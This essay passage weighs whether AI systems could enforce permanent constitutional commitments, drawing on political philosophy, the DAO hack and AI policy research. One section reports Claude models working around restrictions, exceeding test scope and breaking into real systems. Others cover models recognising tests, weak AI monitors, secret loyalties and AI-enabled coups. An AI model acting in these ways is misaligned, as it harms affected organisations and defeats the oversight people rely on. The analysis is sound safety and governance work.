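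The last part of this reply assumes that the institution is dominant, but it will stay dominant only if its AI systems stay loyal. Each assumption depends on the other, and a country in a close race could not count on either. Finnveden and colleagues add that if alignment fails, misaligned AI would probably take over, rather than ordinary human politics returning. Even if they are right, the original commitment would be lost.

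MacAskill thinks dominance is fairly likely. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could quickly become decisive. A country could also use AI to make its constitution permanent without controlling the rest of the world. This would last only if the country stayed independent, perhaps because new technology had made defence much easier than attack.

Many people also doubt permanence because history has been full of upheaval. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably too, until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that societies have a stable state to settle into. To argue that they do, he relies on the technologies themselves and on what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty,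 and so on.

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the rulers have a 90% chance of surviving each period and each period is twice as long as the one before. They need seventeen periods to pass a million years, and their chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^17, or about 17%. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. Lasting lock-in therefore requires both that each period of security lead to a longer one and that the risk keep falling from one period to the next.

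### How reliable are AI systems now?

Current AI systems do not follow rules reliably enough to enforce a permanent commitment. An enforcer would have to respect the limits on its own power even when they made its task harder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own use of its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. In most of the cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

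A more serious case happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The imaginary judges had an error rate of 1%. But the testers had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so 21% isn't its failure rate in ordinary use.

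Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company then ran a much larger search, with a more reassuring result: it checked about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate either, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to do this kind of harm. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. This is close to the supervision that Finnveden and colleagues propose, and it has the same weakness, because the reviewer may miss a problem for the same reason that the other model caused it.

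Testing may also show less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. Finnveden and colleagues expect testers who are at least as capable as the system to notice any clue that could give a test away. The four break-ins suggest that an enforcer that had been through thousands of simulations might also make the opposite mistake and treat a real emergency as another exercise.

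None of this refutes their argument, which claims only that the problems could eventually be solved, perhaps after much more research. But it does make it hard to justify entrusting an irreversible commitment to AI systems soon, especially since outsiders can't yet confirm that the systems are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the claim mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. An AI system able to enforce a constitution against a hostile government would not have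 those limits.

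## Which of the old ways out would AI enforcement close?

Each of the six ways out of a permanent commitment has depended on people who cooperated, such as judges who accepted a new reading of it or soldiers who wouldn't defend the old order. AI enforcement closes a way out if it replaces the people needed for it. A government could replace them with AI at three levels.

At the lowest level, AI only advises judges. In the imaginary republic that forbids a standing army, it could tell the supreme court that a gendarmerie of 40,000 men with tanks is an army, and the court could ignore it. At the middle level, AI also runs the administration, including salaries, the register of laws and purchasing, so it could refuse to buy the tanks. But the police and soldiers would still be human, and they could seize the data centres. At the highest level, AI also controls armed force, and could stop both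 the gendarmerie's recruiting and the seizure of the data centres.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges, so the lowest level needs little new technology. The highest level needs AI far more reliable than any that exists.

The table assumes that the AI enforces the founders' reading as they intended and that nobody can alter it afterwards. Both assumptions are generous.

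| Way out | Whose cooperation it needs | AI advises judges | AI also runs the administration | AI also controls force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Judges | Open | Mostly closed | Closed |
| Two-step amendment | Legislators, and officials who accept the result | Open | Mostly closed | Closed |
| Replacement | Voters or a convention, and officials who obey the new text | Open | Open only to people who can build a second administration | Closed |
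| Lawful exit | Whoever the text names | Open | Open | Open |
| Open disregard | Many people who do nothing | Open, but harder to hide | Closed for anything that needs the administration | Closed |
| Overthrow | Soldiers | Open | Open | Closed, except to a stronger foreign power |

### Whose reading would the AI follow?

Reinterpretation depends on judges, so an AI enforcer closes this route only if its designers tell it not to follow judges' rulings. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers what such a system should do instead, and proposes AI agents that stay loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The law would place duties on these agents directly, without giving them the full rights of a legal person.

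A law-following agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Or it could predict how a court would rule and act on that prediction. This leaves the meaning of the law to human judges, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore some facts that help it predict rulings, such as a judge taking bribes, because expecting to win a case through corruption doesn't make its conduct legal.

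An AI enforcer that follows the courts would leave reinterpretation open as a way out, and make it faster. When the Honduran court struck down the ban on re-election in 2015, election officials and police still had to go along with the ruling. With AI in those jobs, one ruling could change how the whole government acts the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about giving a single American district judge this much power, and suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge, but it would do little in a country whose government has just replaced the top judges, as El Salvador's did in 2021. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether a US president, whose legal interpretations bind the executive branch, could bind its AI agents in the same way.

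An enforcer that follows the founders' stored views instead would close the route, but it would also make the founders' and engineers' mistakes permanent. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of internet law, describes a service that the US government sponsored to help Iranians get around censorship. Its pornography filter blocked every site with "ass" in its name, including the State Department's site for American embassies.

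Vague wording makes such mistakes more likely, because somebody has to decide in advance how to interpret it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who keeps to the words, or a purposivist, who looks to the aim behind them. A textualist enforcer might let the republic buy ten thousand armed drones, since drones are arguably not an army. If the founders had feared coups, a purposivist enforcer might forbid the drones and disband the riot police too. Choosing between these approaches would be a constitutional decision, probably made before anyone had thought of such a case.

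### Votes that the administration won't recognise

A two-step amendment needs a parliament to vote twice and officials to treat the result as law. Under AI enforcement, the republic's parliament could still vote to repeal Article 80, which protects the ban on an army, and then vote to repeal the ban itself. But an AI administration instructed to treat Article 80 as also protected from repeal would leave both articles in the register and refuse to pay the new regiments.

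Portugal's 1989 constitutional revision held because nearly everyone with power accepted it. If Portugal had built an AI administration in 1976, the ministries would have gone on treating the nationalisations as irreversible, even with two-thirds of parliament opposed.

Replacement would change in a similar way. In Roznai's theory, an eternity clause binds parliament but leaves the people free to write a new constitution. AI enforcement would leave them that right but make it harder to use. The delegates of 1787 could ignore the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation because officials in the ratifying states were willing to work for the new government. A convention facing an AI administration would need to recruit its own tax collectors, clerks and judges, human or artificial. That would be expensive but possible, unless the old administration also had an army.

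### Exits that the text allows

AI enforcement would leave lawful exits open, because an enforcer that blocked one would be breaking the commitment. It might even make them safer to use, since a province that followed the secession procedure would not have to worry that the central government would change its mind and send troops.

But exit clauses often depend on somebody's judgment. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, let each side decide whether "extraordinary events" justified leaving, so an AI enforcer would just process the notice. If the drafters had required it to check whether the events were real, it might have blocked the American withdrawal of 2002. An AI enforcer would also enforce bans on leaving that governments now ignore. Ukraine suspended the landmine convention in July 2025, although the convention doesn't allow a country at war to leave. If an AI enforcer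 had controlled Ukraine's arsenals, it would have had to withhold mines from an army facing an invasion.

In their Forethought paper on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An eternity clause with such an exception would amount to a demanding amendment rule. AI could make that rule harder to cheat, for example by counting the votes. An AI count would probably have been more honest than the official one in Congo-Brazzaville in 2015, when officials reported 93% support for a new constitution.

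### When nobody bothers to enforce the rule

AI would change open disregard more than any other way out, and legal scholars have studied the problem for years as "perfect enforcement". Zittrain, writing about video recorders and phones that their makers can alter remotely, describes three kinds of control. The maker can design a device so that it can't be used for something forbidden, change it after a court order, or have it report on its owner.

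Zittrain's main example is a patent case. In August 2006 a court in Texas ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of its infringing boxes within thirty days. Millions of the boxes were already in people's homes. The company could disable them with one software update, whereas no police force would have gone from house to house to collect them. A higher court had suspended the order when he wrote, so the boxes still worked.

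Enforcement by people is limited because they get tired and have other things to do. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, notes that systems for reading car number plates produce so many alerts that officers often turn them off. An AI administration could follow up every alert. The 2026 workshop report cites research on what would happen if AI monitored every website for breaches of European data protection law. Rules that regulators rarely apply would suddenly matter much more than the legislators intended.

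The same could happen to constitutions. Norway's clause protecting the "spirit" of its 1814 constitution has survived because nobody enforces it. An AI that enforced it might have blocked the admission of Jews to the country in 1851 or votes for women in 1913.

Custers argues that some disobedience is useful, because people who break a rule can show that it is no longer fair. He compares this to evolution, in which small deviations in DNA make natural selection possible. If technology makes a breach impossible, no case reaches a court and nobody has reason to reconsider the rule. The argument works well for protesters and for the drivers and internet users in most of his examples. It is weaker for eternity clauses, which mainly bind governments, because a president who ignores a term limit can jail the people who would otherwise judge whether the deviation was an improvement.

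O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and that AI probably shouldn't follow the law perfectly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also warns that AI systems which never contest an entrenched interpretation would create new problems. But if an enforcer may sometimes break or contest the rules, its discretion becomes a new way out, and people will look for arguments that persuade it to do so.

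### When the soldiers are machines

Finnveden and his co-authors divide rebellions into two kinds. In some, the regime's own supporters, such as its army, launch a coup or allow one. In others, the rebels win even though those supporters fight for the regime. Replacing the supporters with loyal AI systems would end rebellions of the first kind. The second kind would become hopeless if the regime were far stronger than its population.

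Most recorded overthrows are of the first kind or come from abroad. Soldiers removed Niger's president in 2010. In Burkina Faso in 2014, a popular uprising brought down Blaise Compaoré, and the army took power instead of defending him. An AI army would have stayed loyal to whoever or whatever commanded it.

AI enforcement would not rule out foreign invasion, because an AI army can lose a war too. Invasion ended Albania's clause in 1939 and the French republic's in 1940. The Forethought paper treats this danger as solved only if the world becomes highly unified, for example under a world government. A single country with a perfectly loyal AI army would still depend on its neighbours not to invade, much as Belgium did in 1914.

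If AI runs the administration but people still serve as soldiers, overthrowing the government might even become easier. Instead of winning over thousands of officials in hundreds of offices, coup plotters might only have to capture a few data centres and find someone who can give the system new instructions.

### The DAO: rules that nobody was supposed to change

No government has used a machine to enforce an eternity clause. The nearest precedent is The DAO, an investment fund without managers that opened in the spring of 2016. It ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that all keep the same ledger and run the same programs. Investors spent about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, on tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. Under the fund's terms, its program code overrode any description of it in ordinary language, so the code was supposed to settle who owned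 what.

The DAO's code let a member who disagreed with the others move their share of the money into a separate fund. When a member asked to leave, the code sent their ether before reducing their balance. An attacker wrote a program that sent another request to leave each time it received a payment. If the attacker's balance was 100, The DAO would pay out 100, receive the next request before it had updated the balance, and pay another 100 because the recorded balance was still 100.

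On 17 June 2016 the attacker used this method to drain about 3.6 million ether, worth over $50 million. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that this was legal because the code allowed it. The DAO's own terms gave that argument some support.

The same code required the money to stay in the new fund for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond. Ethereum's developers first planned an update that would make the network refuse any transaction with the stolen ether, but dropped it when programmers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. They then wrote software that changed the ledger itself. On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, it moved The DAO's ether into a program that paid investors back. No rule of The DAO or Ethereum provided for such a transfer. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% supported the change, although the holders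 of most ether didn't take part.

Nobody could force the people who ran the computers to install the new software. Most installed it, and their version kept the name Ethereum. A minority refused on principle and kept using the old ledger, where the attacker's withdrawals still stood. That ledger became Ethereum Classic, and both ledgers are still running.

This was closer to replacement than to amendment. Like the delegates of 1787, the majority started a new system without following the old one's procedures, and the new system succeeded because enough of the people who mattered joined. This suggests that automated rules hold only while the people who run the machines accept them. A later case supports this. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that many Ethereum wallets relied on, which froze about 514,000 ether. The owners proposed another rescue, but too few people supported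 it, and the money is still frozen. Ethereum's code was no better protected than in 2016, but its users had become less willing to make exceptions.

The lesson may not carry over to an AI enforcer with weapons. Ethereum's computers ran whatever software their owners installed and couldn't resist. An AI system that controlled the police could treat installing new software as an attack on the constitution. Users who disagreed about The DAO could also split up, because anyone can copy a ledger. Citizens who disagree about a constitution can't split this way, because they can't copy the capital. So the lesson probably holds at the lowest and middle levels of AI enforcement. At the highest level, it holds only as long as the people who run the machines can still change them.

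### Who can update the enforcer?

An AI enforcer will need updates, because engineers will find faults in it and opponents will invent new weapons. Whoever controls the updates can change what the enforcer does, and so holds something close to the amending power, whatever the constitution says about amendments. Zittrain made a similar point about consumer devices, that once only the maker can change them, a government that wants to control their users needs to pressure only one company.

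Drafters could divide control over updates, for example by requiring the consent of parliament, the highest court and several provinces. They could also protect the hardware. *Law-Following AI* suggests chips that would run an AI agent only if an approved body had certified it as law-following. But the government will then try to appoint its friends to that body, as governments in Hungary and Pakistan did with their courts. This is the same regress that makes it useless to add a second clause to protect the first, and it ends with the people who control updates and certification.

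The people approving changes to an AI enforcer might not understand them. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther points out that if AI helps to write laws and secure compliance with them, regulating AI comes to depend on AI too. Members of parliament voting on an update to their enforcer would need expert help to understand the update's effects, and the best help available might come from the enforcer itself.

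Drafters could instead forbid all updates. This would close the route, but it would also make any undiscovered fault permanent. The drafters might believe their system was sound and be wrong, as the DAO's programmers were about their code.

### Rival enforcers and the unfinished years

Other countries would limit what any one enforcer could do. Zittrain thought that under perfect enforcement, the main protection against a mistaken ban would be that governments disagree about what to ban. A book that one country erased from every device might survive in another. Similarly, exiles could keep an abandoned constitutional tradition alive abroad, and a foreign government with its own AI could support them.

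This protection would weaken if enforcers cooperated. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that governments could enforce the duty to deploy only law-following AI by deploying AI agents that refuse to deal with any agent that isn't verifiably law-following. If states used the same method to uphold each other's constitutions, a reform movement might be unable to do business with any bank's or supplier's AI in the participating countries.

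AI enforcement would also take years to build, and the old ways out would stay open in the meantime. Opponents who could see them closing would have a reason to act early. Research by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton suggests that this delay would be risky, because a constitution's risk of ending first peaks at about age ten. Kazakhstan's single-term limit of 2022 would have needed a working enforcer in under four years.

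A government can also change its mind before it finishes building the enforcer. A president who supported an AI-enforced term limit in his first year might find reasons in his fifth to delay the last stage of the work.

### A ruler whose officials cannot refuse

All of this assumes that the AI serves the commitment. If it served the ruler instead, a permanent commitment would be easier to break than it is now. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey their boss and take the law into account only if breaking it might get the boss into trouble. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to help. A government staffed by AI henchmen would lack this safeguard.

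The problem would reach well below the head of state. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. A US statute lets the prisoner sue a human warden, and the fear of being sued restrains some wardens. An AI warden that did the same would not count as a person under the statute, and in a state with strong legal immunity the prisoner could not sue anyone. Few participants at the 2025 workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

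Zittrain points out that besides refusing, officials also delay, leak and complain. The public learned that the FBI had turned a car's built-in microphone into a listening device only because the manufacturer objected in court. Zittrain expected technology to reduce the number of people a government needs to use its power on a large scale, and AI agents could reduce it much further than the devices he had in mind.

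*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case and describes three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone involved in building AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help build. A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in a constitutional enforcer, because everyone would have agreed to arm it in the belief that it served no particular person or group.

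Human refusal gives some protection now, though it is easy to exaggerate how much. In 1941 only one French judge refused to swear loyalty to Marshal Pétain. But rulers can't know in advance which officials will obey, and that uncertainty deters them. Refusal has also changed outcomes. Soldiers overthrew Mamadou Tandja in Niger in 2010, and he would have stayed in power if his army had been made up of henchmen. If law-following agents had run his administration, he could not have held the referendum that the highest court had forbidden, provided that the agents still recognised the judges he had dismissed.

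That condition is the weak point of law-following AI as a protection for eternity clauses. Such AI works well against a ruler who openly defies the courts, but modern presidents who want to stay in office usually look for a legal argument instead. In El Salvador, law-following agents might have refused to help remove the constitutional judges in May 2021 if they thought the removal was illegal. But if they had accepted the new judges, they would also have had to accept the ruling that let Nayib Bukele run again. Human officials could at least have resigned or talked to journalists.

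An AI enforcer is also harder to build than AI henchmen. A ruler who wants henchmen needs AI that does what he intends. This problem is unsolved, but most alignment researchers work on it, and companies have a strong incentive to solve it because customers want obedient products. An enforcer has to do what its makers intended and then refuse everyone who later gains control of it, including the government that supplies its electricity. Obedient AI will therefore probably arrive first. If it does, a government that has automated its ministries and army will be able to ignore its eternity clause more easily than before, at least until someone else can block its orders.

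## Should any commitment be made impossible to undo?

No government has yet made a promise that its successors could not break. If AI enforcement changes that, drafters will have to decide whether any commitment deserves to be unbreakable. People have argued for more than two centuries about whether one generation may bind the next, mostly assuming that the living could eventually undo what they had inherited.

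### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued in a letter to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but do not own it. He reasoned that if a man could burden his land with debts for ever, he could spend the income of people not yet born, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of whole societies. He compared two generations to two independent nations, with no court above them to make one pay the other's debts.

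He then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts, using a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which the same number of people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then the majority that adopted a law no longer exists. If the government still enforces the law, Jefferson wrote, "it is an act of force and not of right."

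Jefferson preferred laws that expire to laws that the living must repeal. Repeal, he argued, requires a majority to organise and get past bribery, factions and unequal representation, whereas a law with an expiry date ends without anyone having to act.

Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He pointed out that the obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal would also make a good one hard to renew, and a country that failed to renew its constitution in time would have no government. Most property rights depend on laws, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He also thought the living owe something to the dead, who left them improvements as well as debts. A war to repel a conqueror benefits later generations, so they can fairly help pay for it.

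Madison relied instead on tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. He argued that Jefferson needed this idea too. Majority rule binds young people who never agreed to it, so without tacit assent each of them would have to accept it explicitly when they reached adulthood.

### Burke and Paine on the Parliament of 1688

After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament submitted to King William and Queen Mary on behalf of itself and its posterity "for ever". The politician Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that if the English had ever had a right to choose their kings, they had renounced it then for all their descendants. He described English liberties as "an entailed inheritance", meaning property that each holder must pass on intact. He also called society a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who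 are to be born" (quoted in The Catholic Thing's *A Fruitful Partnership*, 2008).

Thomas Paine answered Edmund Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791). Paine accepted that the Parliament of 1688 could act for the people who had elected it, but not for people living a century later. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies, and said Parliament might as well have voted to live for ever.

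Paine did not think laws had to expire, though. He held that an old law stays in force because the living have not repealed it, and he counted their failure to repeal it as consent. People living under a clause that cannot be repealed have not consented even in this weak sense. Madison's argument from tacit assent has the same limit, because silence shows agreement only if objecting could have had some effect.

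Burke's comparison with an inheritance is a good argument for changing old institutions slowly but a poor one for making them permanent. Burke said that inheritance left room for improvement, and the unborn members of his partnership would have no say in a rule that nobody could change.

### Ulysses among people who disagree

The legal theorist Stephen Holmes has given the best-known modern defence of binding later generations. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) explains his argument that a large group cannot decide anything together until it has a way of deciding. If the losers could reopen the voting rules after every vote, no decision would stand. Founders who make those rules hard to change therefore give later generations an ability to decide together that they would otherwise lack.

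The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to bans on certain laws because they remove some outcomes, whereas voting rules leave every outcome open. Defenders of such bans usually compare the founders to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would cloud his judgment. But a later majority that disagrees with the founders may be thinking just as clearly as they were. Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would be enough to guard against a passing panic.

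He also notes that Ulysses gave his crew exact orders, whereas judges must decide for themselves what an abstract principle requires. An AI enforcer that based its answers on the founders' stored views would be more like the crew, which partly meets this objection. But it would make the problem of disagreement worse, because a later majority could never persuade it that the founders had been wrong.

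Waldron's chapter *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* calls taking part in making the laws "the right of rights", and accepts that democracy also depends on other rights, such as free speech. He objects to judges having the final decision when citizens disagree about what those rights mean, and points out that American courts struck down about 150 labour laws between 1885 and 1930. He thinks the objection holds even when the people once voted for the constitutional constraint. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, summarises the reason as being that an undemocratic policy is still undemocratic if the people adopt it democratically.

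Kis replies that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions, so even perfectly rational people have a reason to commit themselves to a better one. He adds that elected representatives also use their own judgment, so Waldron's objection to judges would count against parliaments too. This is a reasonable defence of constitutions that are hard to change, but it gives little support to clauses that nobody can change, because a procedure can be stable without being eternal.

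### When the people cannot start again

Roznai gives a different answer in *Necrocracy or Democracy?* (necrocracy is rule by the dead). His answer rests on his theory of delegation, in which an eternity clause binds parliament but not the people. In his book, he writes that such clauses "invite" the people's constituent power to return.

The argument works best where the people have a practical way to accept the invitation. Jakob Hohnerlein, a German legal scholar, notes in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024) that the constitutions of Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador include a legal procedure for replacing them. In countries without such a procedure, the people depend on officials and soldiers to accept the new constitution.

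AI enforcement could remove that possibility. Suppose nine in ten voters want a new constitution and elect a convention to write one, but the AI systems that run the police classify the convention as an unlawful assembly and break it up. The people would still have the right Roznai describes but could not use it, so the old constitution would no longer meaningfully rest on their consent.

Founders who rely on Roznai's argument would therefore have to tell the enforcer to accept a new constitution if the people make one, and define what counts as the people's decision. Without a strict definition, a president could satisfy the enforcer with a rigged referendum, like the one in Congo-Brazzaville in 2015. But a definition that specifies who votes, how, and by what majority would turn the eternity clause into an amendment rule that is hard to meet.

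### What people have wanted to fix for ever

American drafters twice tried to protect slavery from constitutional amendment. The US Constitution protected the import of enslaved people until 1808. South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803 and brought in roughly 40,000 captives before the protection ended. The Corwin Amendment of 1861 would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in a state. Abraham Lincoln, who thought slavery was wrong but wanted to hold the Union together, said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making this protection "express and irrevocable".

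The Corwin Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1861, would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Roznai thinks a later amendment could still have undone it, because the amending power cannot limit itself. In 1865 the states instead ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. If the Corwin Amendment had been ratified and an incorruptible enforcer had upheld it, abolitionists would have had to defeat the enforcer before they could end slavery.

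A permanent ban on slavery looks like a much better candidate. Even Jefferson, in an 1824 letter to the English reformer John Cartwright, wrote that nothing is unchangeable except "the inherent and unalienable rights of man." But he enslaved more than 600 people during his life, and an enforcer that permanently applied those rights as he did would have excluded all of them from those rights.

Still, by Waldron's standard of equal participation, a ban on slavery has a far better claim to entrenchment than a law protecting slavery. Enslaved people cannot vote or campaign against the law that enslaves them, whereas a ban leaves everyone free to argue about every law, including the ban. Hohnerlein similarly finds it easier to justify entrenching the democratic process and respect for individuals than entrenching cultural traditions or, as Portugal did in 1976, economic policy.

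This test helps drafters choose what to protect, but they can still misunderstand what protecting it requires. West Germany's 1949 constitution permanently guaranteed human dignity, yet in 1957 the Constitutional Court upheld a law punishing sex between men. Parliament legalised sex between men over 21 in 1969. An AI enforcer that applied the 1949 drafters' views would probably still let parliament bring the old law back. Germans came to understand the guarantee better without changing its words. That is a good reason to be more cautious about fixing an interpretation than about fixing a text, but an AI enforcer needs an interpretation to act on.

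### Keeping options open

Longtermists, who think protecting the distant future is a moral priority, worry about permanent mistakes for a related reason. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time deciding what to do next, a period he calls the long reflection. William MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that earlier generations were confident about moral views that now seem appalling and that ours is probably making mistakes too. Both see great value in keeping options open so that later generations can decide with better information.

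A simple calculation shows that this value has limits. Suppose drafters are 90% sure that a rule is right. If they make it permanent, there is a 90% chance that the future has the right rule. If they leave it open, later people might abandon a good rule, with probability *g*, or correct a bad one, with a probability of, say, 50%. The chance of ending up with the right rule is then

0.9 × (1 − *g*) + 0.1 × 0.5

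This is lower than 90% whenever *g* is above about 5.6%. Over thousands of years, the chance that somebody abandons a good rule could easily exceed that, so permanence seems better.

But the calculation leaves out two things. The 90% is the drafters' own estimate, and many of slavery's defenders would have given a higher one. The drafters also don't have to choose now. They could leave the rule open to change for a century and make it permanent later if it still seemed right. Waiting is usually the better choice, unless the opportunity will disappear or someone else will lock in something worse first.

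Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this last danger seriously in their Forethought paper. A society open to every change is also open to a group that wants to end all change. If such a group had only a 0.1% chance of succeeding each year, the society would have a 37% chance of staying open for a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of staying open for five thousand. Some permanent protection may therefore be necessary to prevent worse lock-in, a problem MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, or enshrine some basic human rights.

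An institution strong enough to stop anyone from ever taking permanent control would itself have something close to permanent control. If its designers made a serious mistake, they would have created the danger they meant to prevent. The Forethought paper's partial answer is to increase stability gradually. A society could first make itself secure for a few decades, then settle its values over hundreds of years as it became more confident about them.

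The answer also depends on how lock-in is defined. For Ord, it happens when key features of a civilisation become almost impossible to change. Forethought defines it as change becoming very unlikely. A free country whose citizens will always reject slavery is locked in by Forethought's definition but not by Ord's, and Jefferson and Paine would not have objected to it. The Forethought researchers avoid Ord's definition because it is hard to say what people or AI systems can change if someone has designed them not to want to. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind, which is the difference that matters most to anyone worried about rule by the dead.

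### Between a sunset clause and an eternity clause

Drafters who want a commitment to last can stop short of making it permanent, but they will usually lose some of the trust that a permanent promise could bring.

| Design | How later people can change the rule | Cost in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | It lapses unless they renew it | The promise is worth less as the date approaches |
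| Scheduled review | They can change it on fixed dates, but otherwise it stays | Opponents know when to attack |
| Albert's entrenchment simulator | They cannot for about twenty years, then need large majorities in two separate votes | A lasting majority can break the promise |
| Fixing only the procedure | They can change any policy by following the procedure | No particular policy is safe |

A sunset clause suits a danger that will pass. Suppose a government promises former rebels seats in the cabinet for nineteen years. They may no longer need the seats if they have become an ordinary political party by then. Otherwise, after eighteen years they have no weapons and one year of protection left, and the government only has to wait for it to expire. Rebels who foresee this may refuse to disarm. A temporary ban on amendments may also not last its full term. Roznai notes that the French constitution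 of 1791 was supposed to be unamendable for ten years, but the monarchy it established fell in August 1792.

Scheduled reviews avoid the outcome Madison feared, a country without a government, because the old rule stays in force if nobody agrees on a new one. New Yorkers vote every twenty years on whether to call a constitutional convention, which is close to Jefferson's interval. In 2017 more than four in five voters said no. The vote gives the constitution more recent consent than silence would, although Jefferson would have pointed out that inertia still favours the old text.

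Richard Albert's "entrenchment simulator" starts with a complete ban on amending certain provisions. Existing temporary bans usually last five to ten years, but he thinks new values need about a generation to take hold. Once the ban ended, voters could change a protected provision through two votes five years apart, as he also proposes for amendment rules. More important provisions would need larger majorities. Jefferson might have accepted the initial ban, since most of the adults who adopted it would still be alive when it ended. The design would reassure people who fear a sudden swing in opinion, but it offers less to a minority that expects the majority to stay hostile for decades.

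Holmes's argument supports making only the procedure for change permanent, as does the Forethought paper's suggestion that a stable institution could stay open to democratic votes. But a voting procedure favors some people over others. If an AI enforcer had made Norway's voting rules of 1814 permanent, women and most men would still be unable to vote. So the procedure must also be open to change, perhaps by a more demanding version of itself. An enforcer could then protect people's ability to change the rules, for example by refusing to obey a government that cancelled an election.

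None of this would satisfy a minority that could lose every vote. It could instead ask for a rule that nobody can change without its consent, like the guarantee of each American state's equal vote in the Senate. That would reassure the minority nearly as much as a permanent rule, and it could still agree to change or repeal the rule later. But it could also refuse for ever, even long after it stopped needing protection.
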